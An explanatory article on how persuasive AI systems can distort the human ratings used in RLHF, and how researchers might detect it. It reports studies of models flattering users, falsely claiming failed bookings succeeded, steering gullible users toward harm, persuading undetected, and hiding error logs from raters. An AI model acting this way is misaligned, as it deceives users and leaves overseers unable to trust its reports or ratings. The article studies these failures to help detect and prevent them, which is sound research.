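# Detecting whether a persuasive AI system has distorted the human ratings used to train it

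## What does it mean for persuasion to distort a rating?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of their answers. A rater is anyone whose judgement goes into the training or evaluation data, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. Developers use RLHF because people can often recognise a good answer even when nobody can write down a rule for producing one. Its weakness is that the system learns to produce answers that get high ratings, whether because they are good or because they make a good impression. A confident tone, flattery, or agreement with what the rater already believes may raise the rating of an answer whose content does not deserve it. Researchers cannot observe a rater's reasoning directly, so they have to infer what led to a rating from questions with known answers, experiments,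 later judgements, statistical patterns in the ratings, or the trained system's behaviour.

### How ratings become training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the process in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can answer users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly a rater would score an answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

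*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes an early and influential case, InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3. The researchers used a screening test to choose 40 contractors, who ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model to predict the rankings. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored all the answers without human judgment. The reward model therefore applied what it had learned from the contractors' rankings, including any mistakes, to text that no contractor had seen.

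Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y$ and $y'$, the probability that a rater prefers $y$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

where $r$ is the score of an answer. In words, every answer has a score, and its chance of winning depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. Equal scores give each answer an even chance. A lead of one point gives the leader 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Fitting runs the other way: the developer has the raters' choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable.

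The formula doesn't specify what the score measures. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, the score stands for whatever aspects of the answer the annotator uses to judge it. It could therefore measure accuracy or how confident the answer sounds, depending on which one raters go by.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) includes an example prompt in which a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think the answer is yes but are not sure. One candidate answer tells the user they are basically right and describes the body converting one tissue into the other. A second answer corrects the user by explaining that muscle cannot become fat, though a person who eats too little may lose some muscle.

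Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that 60 raters in 100 prefer the false answer. The Bradley-Terry model then gives it a lead of about 0.4 points. In the idealised form of the last step, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ stands for how hard the developer optimises. If the model gave the false answer one time in five before training, and $\beta$ is 5, it gives that answer about 65% of the time afterwards. This happens even though the raters were sincere and the reward model predicted their preferences correctly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that the reward model learns human approval, and a system can exploit the gap between what people approve and what is good.

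Ratings still carry a good deal of real information. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT, which was trained partly on human ratings, made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. RLHF is also only one part of current training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check replaces the rater. Persuasion can influence training where no such check exists and a rater has to judge the answer.

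### A difference between two ratings, one of them imaginary

Persuasion-induced distortion is the difference between the rating a person gives and the rating the same person would give to the same substance without the persuasive element. Write $s$ for the substance of the answer, $p$ for the persuasive element and $R$ for the rating:

$$D = \mathbb{E}[R(s, \text{with } p)] - \mathbb{E}[R(s, \text{without } p)]$$

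The $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an expected value, because the same person may rate the same text slightly differently from day to day. If, on average, a rater would give the reassuring answer about muscle 4 out of 5 and would give the same claim 2.5 when it is stated flatly, the distortion is 1.5 points.

The second of these ratings is never made. A rater sees one version of an answer and gives it a 4, which is consistent with no distortion or with a distortion of two points. Showing the same person both versions helps less than one might hope, because they have already read the first when they rate the second. A language model can rate each version without having seen the other. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) had four language models mark the same mathematical solutions with and without persuasive cues. With six sets of problems, each kind of cue had 24 chances to raise a score, and an appeal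 to reciprocity did so in 23 of them. The solution stayed the same, so the change in score is $D$ for a machine judge, but it does not show how far people's ratings would move. For people, researchers have to give the two versions to different groups and compare averages, and the difference can look harmless even when a few raters are badly misled.

The definition is also imprecise. Every answer has some tone, so an answer "without the persuasive element" is in practice the same answer in different wording, and the size of the distortion depends on the wording chosen as the baseline. Agreement with the user is also hard to remove, because deleting it from the false answer about muscle would delete the claim itself. One solution is to keep the answer and remove the user's guess from the question, so that the claim no longer flatters anyone. Omission is a harder problem, because an answer that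 leaves out an inconvenient fact differs in substance from one that includes it. Whether its rating counts as distorted depends on whether the baseline includes that fact.

Distortion is also different from error. A correct answer can get a better rating than it deserves because its tone is ingratiating, and an uninformed rater can approve a false answer that isn't written to persuade.

### Other reasons why a rating may be wrong, or only look wrong

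A rater who means to choose the correct answer about muscle but presses the wrong button has made a random error. Other raters slip in the opposite direction, so over many labels these errors largely cancel. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) stresses that, by contrast, averaging does not remove a shift that pushes raters the same way, however many labels the developer buys.

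Carelessness can also shift ratings systematically. Casper and colleagues observe that raters are often paid per example, which rewards cutting corners. A hurried rater might always choose the first answer on the screen, regardless of how the answers are worded. In practice, carelessness and persuasion mix, because a rater who only skims has little to judge by except tone.

Some labels are deliberately false. For example, a malicious annotator could prefer the harmful answer whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, to plant a hidden trigger in the trained system. But a search for dishonest raters will miss persuaded raters, because they report their honest opinions.

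Taste is harder to separate from distortion. Someone reads two correct answers on how to sleep better and picks the one in short, clear steps because it will be easier to follow at midnight. The wording raised the rating without misleading anyone. Lambert regards style as central to what RLHF teaches, since the way a model presents information affects how well people learn from it. The difference $D$ therefore counts as distortion only if the persuasive element has no bearing on the quality that the developer asked the rater to judge. Clear steps do bear on usefulness, but a confident tone by itself is poor evidence of correctness, so a correctness rating that rises with it is distorted. Experiments are needed to tell whether raters were misled or simply liked the style.

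Persuasion by sound evidence does not count as distortion under this definition. For example, a rater may believe that muscle turns into fat, read in a response that the two are different tissues, look it up and change their mind. The argument has raised the rating, but it is part of the response's substance, which the definition holds fixed.

### How a small bias grows in training

Training can amplify a small bias in ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate this effect for raters whose judgement shifts under distressing working conditions. They offer it as a hypothesis and do not claim to have found it in any deployed model, but the same arithmetic applies to persuasion. If a fifth of all comparisons shift by 15 percentage points towards one kind of answer, the overall preference shifts by three points, say from 50% to 53%, and the reward model gives that kind of answer an advantage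 of about 0.12. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of the model giving that kind of answer by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model (the inverse of $\beta$ above). With $\lambda$ at 0.1, an illustrative value, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Training raises the share of agreeing answers if these are over-represented among the answers that the reward model scores highly. For light optimisation the condition is a comparison of two averages:

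$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y) \mid y \text{ agrees}] > \mathbb{E}[r(x,y) \mid y \text{ corrects}]$$

Both averages cover the answers the system gives before this stage of training. Training makes the system agree more often if agreement has the higher average score, and less often if correction does. The size of the change also depends on the starting point. If the system almost never agrees with the false belief, there is almost no agreement for training to amplify. Heavier optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few extreme scores can reverse the direction of the change.

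The paper traces the gap in scores back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create the gap, which depends on the average log-odds with which raters favour agreement in those pairs. Raters can therefore prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs and still produce a reward model that favours correction, if they overwhelmingly prefer the correcting answer in the rest. The exact link between raters and scores assumes that the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences. Where it fits badly, raters' tilt towards agreement guarantees a reward model that favours agreement only if the tilt is large enough to outweigh the misfit.

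To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and decreased on the others, which were the majority.

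This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence that persuasion causes it. The agreeing answers came from a model instructed to support the user and the correcting answers from a model instructed to be accurate, so the two sets may differ in warmth or assertiveness as well as in their claims. The paper acknowledges this, and its experiment did not control for length or intensity of sentiment. The reward models were also small by commercial standards. A more fundamental problem is that the condition compares answers that differ in substance, so it cannot separate the possible reasons for favouring agreement. A rater may have liked an answer's supportive manner, or may already have held the same false belief.

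### Annotators and users

If shared belief explains much of the bias, then who rates the answers should matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because the answer then agrees with the rater's own belief.

A paid annotator typically judges answers to somebody else's question, with little personal stake in the answer and some reason to work fast. Developers can screen and instruct annotators, show them two answers side by side, and have a second annotator judge the same pair. A user who presses thumbs up has asked the question and wants something from the answer, such as reassurance, a booking or a decision to feel good about. Their click records approval of one answer without comparing it to another, so the Bradley-Terry model does not apply directly. But the user knows what they wanted,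 and may find out later whether the advice worked.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list three reasons firms may still want to train on user feedback: it costs the provider nothing, it fits the commercial interest in satisfaction and engagement, and it could help the model adapt its answers to each person. Adapting to each person also makes the feedback easier to exploit. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages contain information about that user, which the model can learn to use in tailoring its tricks. Annotators who chat with the model are an exception, since their messages reveal the same kind of information.

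Williams and colleagues trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gullible users while treating other users properly, even when only 2% of users were gullible. A change confined to 2% of users can move the overall approval rate by at most two percentage points, which is easy to overlook in a summary of ratings.

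Other language models played the users in these experiments, so the results concern what optimisation does with exploitable feedback and don't show how many real users give it. At least some evidence about annotators comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment on misled human evaluators in support of their own results.

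## Why not simply ask the raters?

A developer who suspects that an AI system is misleading its raters could add two questions to the rating form, asking raters why they preferred an answer and whether they felt it was steering them. This takes little effort and requires neither known answers nor an experiment. But the replies help only if raters know what influenced them and notice persuasion when it happens. Since the 1970s, psychologists have questioned whether people know the causes of their own judgements, and in 2026 researchers tested both abilities in people dealing with AI-written text.

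### Knowing one's own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which researchers influenced people's judgements or behaviour and then asked them about it. They concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people use a general theory of what would plausibly cause such a judgement. For example, a person who liked a film may credit the acting because they believe good acting makes people like films. The reason is correct when the theory happens to fit the case. Nisbett and Wilson therefore expected reports to be accurate when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise.

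*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but when explaining their choice they described differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. A rater may do much the same with two AI answers. Raters will readily cite a correct fact or a clear list, because these are respectable reasons for a high rating. They are less likely to mention a confident tone or the answer's place on the screen, even when that determined their rating.

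People can also fail to notice that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1970 experiment in which Bem and McConnell recorded people's opinions on a topic and, a week later, had them write an essay against their own view. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write it moved towards the position in the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one, while a control group remembered correctly. A rater in this position would sincerely but mistakenly say that an AI system's answer had not changed their mind.

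The extent of this problem is disputed. Part of Nisbett and Wilson's case relies on how closely people's accounts of their feelings matched their behaviour, which most of the studies they reviewed did not report. They wrote to the researchers and received figures from only three, all close to zero. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the review was selective and that its data do not hold up when analysed for demand characteristics, the cues that tell participants what an experimenter expects. The paper also disputes Nisbett and Wilson's view that the similarity between outside observers' and participants' explanations is a sign that participants lack special access to their own minds. The two groups might also agree because both are right.

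### Explaining a choice one did not make

Wu tested people's explanations in a setting close to real annotation. Fifty paid participants each read 20 conversations from a public dataset of human preferences and picked the better of two AI replies to each. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants only the reply they had chosen, on a new page, and asked them to justify their choice. On four of these pages, Wu instead showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had chosen it.

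Failing to notice such a substitution is called choice blindness. Psychologists first demonstrated it in 2005 with photographs of faces, and people caught 13% of the swaps as they happened. Wu's participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected, but nine of those 39 described the swap in a questionnaire at the end. They may have noticed something and kept quiet, or the questionnaire may have made them suspicious.

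Wu used language models to sort the justifications by the reply they described, and then checked the results by hand. Apart from the 18 objections, there were three categories:

- In 42 cases (21%), the participant accepted the swap and justified the reply they had rejected. One had chosen a reply explaining that Lucifer's title of "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. The page then displayed a reply claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, which the participant praised as specific and accurate.
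- In 69 cases (34.5%), the justification fitted the reply that the participant had originally chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. Wu calls this recall.
- In 71 cases (35.5%), the justification was too generic to trace to either reply, for example "Good response. I like it".

The accepted swaps are the strongest evidence against relying on explanations, because these participants gave reasons for a preference they had never expressed. A developer could not easily have filtered out these reasons, since justifications after unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. The recall cases are more encouraging, because 62% of the 111 justifications that were specific enough to trace and contained no objection matched the participant's real choice.

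A match still does not show that the stated reason caused the choice. A rater may correctly remember that a reply gave more detail about Columbus but have preferred it for its assured tone. Wu's categories show which text an explanation describes, but the explanation may leave out what caused the preference.

The experiment also provides little evidence about persuasion. Participants chose before the swap, so the swap could not have distorted their choices. Wu studied the effect of corrupted labels separately, by training reward models on them. Many of the preferences were also probably weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and a person who barely prefers one reply has little to remember. The justification page hid the other reply, whereas professional annotators can often see both.

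The sample is also small. Wu estimates that between 86% and 94% of swaps go unnoticed, but that range treats the 200 swaps as independent even though each person contributed four. The rate for trained annotators could be quite different.

### Noticing persuasion as it happens

The best evidence on whether people notice an AI system steering them comes from an experiment on shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five language models. The software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random and treated them as sponsored. Because the choice was random, sponsored books were no better than the rest on average, and people would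 have chosen one about 20% of the time without any promotion.

The researchers varied how the system promoted these books, with about 400 people in each condition. Afterwards they asked whether participants had perceived any bias or steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

| Type of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Reported steering | Accuracy of those who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
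| Search page, sponsored books placed near the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |

The last column gives the average share of the books they named that really were sponsored.

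When the chatbot tried to persuade, it roughly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but fewer than a quarter reported any steering. At least 39% of participants in that condition must have chosen a sponsored book and reported no steering, though some of them would have picked the same book anyway.

People's reports of steering were even less informative when the chatbot concealed its persuasion. It still doubled the share of sponsored choices compared with chance, but only 14.6% of people reported steering, against 10.7% when it described books neutrally. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so a developer could not have relied on the lack of reports to rule out persuasion.

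Even with labels and a warning, 60% of participants reported no steering. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that openly declared promotion did not count as bias. If so, asking has a further weakness, because the answers depend partly on how people understand the question.

Part of the explanation may be that the chatbot's methods were hard to see. It praised sponsored books, but its success was most closely associated with warnings about the other books and flat descriptions of them. A reader can notice exaggerated praise, but is unlikely to notice that a book they have never heard of deserved a warmer description. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people report the influences that stand out. The link with success is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each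 conversation.

Other questions did no better at revealing the influence. People who had talked to the persuading chatbot were about as confident in their choice as everyone else. They also gave the overall experience 4.16 out of 5, the same as people whose chatbot had described the books neutrally. A developer training on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the neutral chatbot.

When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people in the persuasion condition who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about five percentage points. Many may have been happy with the book, since the chatbot recommended titles that matched their requests. Choosing a sponsored book is therefore weaker evidence of harm than approving a false answer. The models were also following instructions to persuade and had not learned to do so from ratings.

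### How strong the unnoticed influence can be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants chatted by text with a person or an AI system without knowing which. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing, moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did. AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI system increased the average donation by 21 pence, and professional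 fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from the number of claims the AI systems make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The definition of distortion excludes persuasion by sound evidence, but sound evidence cannot fully explain the advantage if false claims work as well as true ones.

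Participants could barely tell when they were being given inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether the other party had lied or made things up, and compared their answers with the share of claims an automated fact-checker had found inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Mistakes by the fact-checker would lower the correlation, so participants may have been somewhat more perceptive than it suggests. But they were also just as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Asking raters "Did this answer teach you something?" could therefore reward a system for making things up.

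These were political conversations with AI systems instructed to persuade, and a rater checking a single answer to a factual question may be more alert. Among people who took part in a follow-up five to ten months later, the systems' influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But raters usually give their rating straight after reading, when the influence is likely to be strongest.

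### What raters' reports can still be used for

Raters' reports are most useful when they are specific enough to check. In the shopping experiment, most people who said that the persuading chatbot had steered them could identify the books it was promoting. So a complaint about a particular sentence or recommendation is worth investigating even if only one rater in a hundred makes it, since the other 99 raters' silence is only weak evidence that the answer is fine.

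Explanations can also reveal faults unrelated to persuasion. If a rater argues for the answer they supposedly rejected, they may have clicked the wrong button, or the software may have recorded the wrong choice. If a rater cites a fact as their reason for preferring an answer, the developer can check it. If it is false, the rating is suspect, whatever the rater's real reason was.

Raters are also a good source on what they wanted from an answer, which helps researchers separate distortion from taste. If many raters say they trusted an answer because it sounded certain, researchers can test this by varying how certain the answer sounds. They should also test features that no rater mentions. In the stocking experiment, a researcher who tested only the reasons people gave would have missed the effect of position.

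## What can ratings alone not tell us?

Since raters often cannot say what influenced them, a developer might study only their ratings. Suppose raters approve 70% of a system's answers to factual questions. It may be that 70% of the answers are right and the raters judge perfectly. Or only half may be right, with the raters approving all of those and 40% of the wrong ones, which also gives 70% approval (50% + 20%).

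### One approval rate, several explanations

Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that raters approve, and $f$ the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. The overall approval rate is

$$A = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

The developer observes $A$ but none of the three quantities on the right, and many combinations of them give the same result:

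| Answers that are right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 10% | 70% |
| 70% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 60% | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| 50% | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 40% | 100% | 50% | 70% |

Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind being collected would be enough to determine it. A million more ratings would measure the 70% approval rate more precisely, but they would not determine how many answers are right. Even if the developer knew that raters never reject a right answer, accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 70%.

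Trends in ratings are just as ambiguous. If approval rises from 60% to 70% after a round of training, the system may have become more accurate. It may also still be right half the time, while raters now approve 40% of its wrong answers instead of 20%.

Asking raters to compare two answers does not solve the problem, because a preference label records which answer won but not why. In the earlier example, the false answer about muscle led by about 0.4 points. Suppose each score is the sum of quality $q$ and persuasion $d$. The raters' choices determine the difference in $q + d$ between the two answers, but any split of that difference between $q$ and $d$ fits the choices equally well. The false answer might be 0.4 points higher in quality, or it might be 0.6 points lower and gain a full point from its reassuring tone.

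### Why more raters may not help

Having several people rate each answer does add some information. Two perfect raters would never disagree about a factual answer, but two raters who each independently approve 40% of wrong answers would disagree about 48% of them. If half the answers are wrong, that is 24% of all answers, which a developer would notice.

Agreement between raters can be used to estimate their accuracy only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose half the answers are wrong, and 40% of the wrong ones mislead every rater while the rest mislead none. The raters would then agree about every answer, just as perfect raters would, but they would all be wrong about a fifth of them. High agreement shows that raters are responding to the same thing, but that could be a persuasive tone as easily as correctness.

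Majority voting has a similar weakness. If a wrong answer misleads each of five independent raters with probability $p$, the chance that it misleads at least three of them is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

When $p$ is 0.4, the majority approves the wrong answer about 32% of the time, so voting helps. When $p$ is 0.6, the majority approves it about 68% of the time, so voting makes things worse. Adding raters strengthens both effects, and with 101 raters the figures are about 2% and 98%.

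Taking a majority vote may not reduce errors even if raters are misled less than half the time on average, because $p$ can differ from one answer to the next. Suppose half of the wrong answers are persuasive and mislead each rater with probability 0.7, while the other half mislead each rater with probability 0.1. A single rater approves 40% of the wrong answers on average. A majority of five approves about 84% of the persuasive ones and 1% of the others, or 42% overall, so collecting five times as many ratings slightly raises the false positive rate.

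There is reason to expect training to produce shared errors, which are mistakes that many raters make in the same direction. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and the paper is about AI agents that carry out safety research. But the same reasoning applies to any system rewarded for passing human review.

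Correlation between raters also makes the data less precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200 under the same conditions. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters, and the margin of error on a 70% approval rate is about 13 percentage points instead of 3. The 0.1 figure is illustrative, since nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. Hiring more independent raters would reduce this uncertainty but would not correct any error that all the raters share.

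Checking whether raters agree can even do harm, because a developer who dismisses raters for often disagreeing with the majority may dismiss the ones who noticed the AI's mistakes.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters can also all make the same mistake because none of them has seen the relevant facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a mathematical theory of this situation. In one of its examples, an AI agent has to install the software package CUDA, and the rater sees only a log of the agent's work. A failed installation normally produces an error message, but the agent can suppress it with a command. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or failed and hid the error.

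In the theory, the rater assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced the log, and the rating is the average of their values, weighted by those probabilities. As an invented example, suppose that leaving the computer alone is worth 0 points, failing openly is worth −4, and failing and hiding the error is worth −5. If the rater sees a log that shows no error and thinks a hidden failure is 20% likely, the rating is −1. The agent gets −1 for hiding a failure and −4 for showing it, so training favours hiding. Showing the error earns a higher rating only if the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 80% likely.

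Lang and colleagues use this gap to define deception. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ the value the rater gives it after seeing only the log. The overestimation error is

$$E^{+}(s) = \max\bigl(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\bigr)$$

The overestimation error for the hidden failure is 4 points. The underestimation error $E^{-}$ measures the opposite mistake. A system shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference system if its average overestimation error and average rating are both higher. The definition involves only averages, so a system can meet it without intending to deceive anyone. If right answers count as 1 and wrong answers as 0, the average overestimation error is the share of all answers that are wrong but approved. In the opening example, that share is zero with perfect raters and 20% with raters who approve 40% of the wrong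 answers.

The main theorem compares the system that is truly best with the system that gets the best ratings. It assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that neither system is best by the other's standard. The best-rated system must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Overjustification means sacrificing real value to correct a rater's unduly low opinion. For example, an agent might print a long log that the rater would rather not read, because the rater would otherwise doubt that the task had succeeded.

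The proof uses the fact that a system's average rating minus its average true value equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The best-rated system has a higher average rating and a lower average true value than the truly best system, so this difference is larger for the best-rated system. Raters must therefore overestimate the best-rated system more, underestimate it less, or both.

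The theorem does not give the size of the effect, and it describes the end point of perfect training on unlimited comparisons. It also covers only part of what persuasion can do. Lang and colleagues leave out cases where the system itself reports the outcome to the rater, such as an AI asset manager that falsely claims investments are growing. They also treat the rater's way of interpreting a log as fixed, but a persuasive system could change it.

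### Modelling what raters believe

A developer who knew how raters interpret what they see could try to correct the ratings. In the CUDA example, the developer would treat the −1 as a combined rating of several possibilities and infer the value of each. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes works but can fail even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs.

Ratings alone cannot tell us what a rater values when two different sets of values would lead to the same ratings of everything the rater could see. For instance, a successful installation of CUDA produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and gives that log 5 points. The rater may value both kinds of success at 5, or may value success without suppression at 0 and success with suppression at 10. The ratings are the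 same either way, but a system trained on the second set of values would learn to suppress error messages.

Lang and colleagues call the undetermined part the ambiguity and write it as

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{B}$ contains the rater's beliefs and turns the values of events into ratings of logs. Its kernel, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, consists of all changes in value that leave every rating the same. The set $\operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ consists of the values that can arise by adding up a reward for each state along the way. If these two sets share only zero, the ratings determine the true values up to a constant, which makes no difference to training.

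The ambiguity disappears in the long-log example, so the developer can recover the true values there. Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated raters in four settings drawn from the two examples. The corrected version of RLHF found the best behaviour in three settings, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory leaves the values ambiguous in that setting. They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumptions about a rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values.

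Real raters don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe them as judging features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole. In their model, the rating is the sum of the features the rater believes are present, each weighted by how much the rater likes or dislikes it.

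In one example, a rater approves a valid program without noticing its security hole. If the rater has never noticed a hole in any program, the ratings contain no information about how much the rater minds them. A reward function that rewards the system for creating security holes would fit the ratings perfectly. Showing the rater one more program, with a hole that they do notice, solves the problem. If the rater gives the first program 2 points and an otherwise identical program with a visible hole −3, a hole evidently lowers the rating by 5 points, so the first program should also get −3.

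In general, ratings are sufficient if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater believed they saw. The developer doesn't need to know exactly which features the rater uses. A broader model is enough if it can represent everything the rater's model can and leaves no ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large AI model, but their work is theoretical.

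The method is somewhat circular as a way of detecting persuasion. To correct the first program's rating, the developer has to know that the program contained a hole and that the rater missed it. That information has to come from outside the ratings.

### Assuming that raters are rarely wrong

A less demanding approach is to assume a limit on how often people are wrong, without knowing which questions they get wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) applies this idea to debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Asking the judge more questions can compensate for random errors, but if the errors are systematic, the debate has to avoid relying on the questions people get wrong, even though nobody knows which those are. Irving therefore assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction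 $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from a specified distribution.

If we assume that raters in the opening example misjudge at most 5% of the answers, a 70% approval rate means that between 65% and 75% of the answers are right. This rules out the possibility that only half are right, because raters would then have to misjudge at least 20% of them.

In Irving's version of debate, the system attacking a claim may overrule the human's judgement on up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. If the debaters have unlimited ability, the defender can win only if it has an argument that survives that many errors. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have realistic limits.

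An error rate measured on ordinary answers may greatly underestimate how often raters are wrong about answers that training has selected because people approve of them. Similarly, people might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer a discussion so that most of its questions fall within that 1%.

Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, objected that nobody can check $\varepsilon$ by experiment on questions with no true answers to compare with. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce more accurate answers, which gives some idea of the error rate if the distribution is known. Otherwise, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly. That would show how much protection is possible while the system still makes progress, but people might still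 be wrong more often than that value of $\varepsilon$ allows.

Dai also suggested that the protection could be too strong. If a claim depends on a handful of judgements, an opponent could overrule them all and defeat the claim even when it is true. A year later, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving co-wrote, gave another reason for doubt, arguing that existing forms of debate have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

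### What information would decide between the explanations

The most direct remedy is a set of reference answers, which are judgments of correctness made independently of the ratings. Suppose the developer has ten different answers known to be wrong. Perfect raters would reject them all. If raters instead approve each one with probability 0.4, independently of the others, the chance that they reject all ten is only 0.6%. A small test can therefore settle the opening example, provided the ten answers are typical of the system's wrong answers. The test would not show whether the raters were persuaded or didn't know the subject.

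Randomisation can show whether wording affects ratings. If raters are randomly assigned to see the same claims in either confident or plain wording, and approval is 70% for the confident wording and 58% for the plain, the wording accounts for the difference, provided the groups are large enough to rule out chance. This works even when nobody knows which claims are true, but without that knowledge it cannot show whether 58% is the right figure.

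Asking raters to judge a response again later is useful when the facts emerge with time, for example when a user finds out that a booking never went through. A lower second rating then suggests that the original was too high. The second judgement has to be better informed than the first, since a rater who still relies on what the system told them may repeat the mistake.

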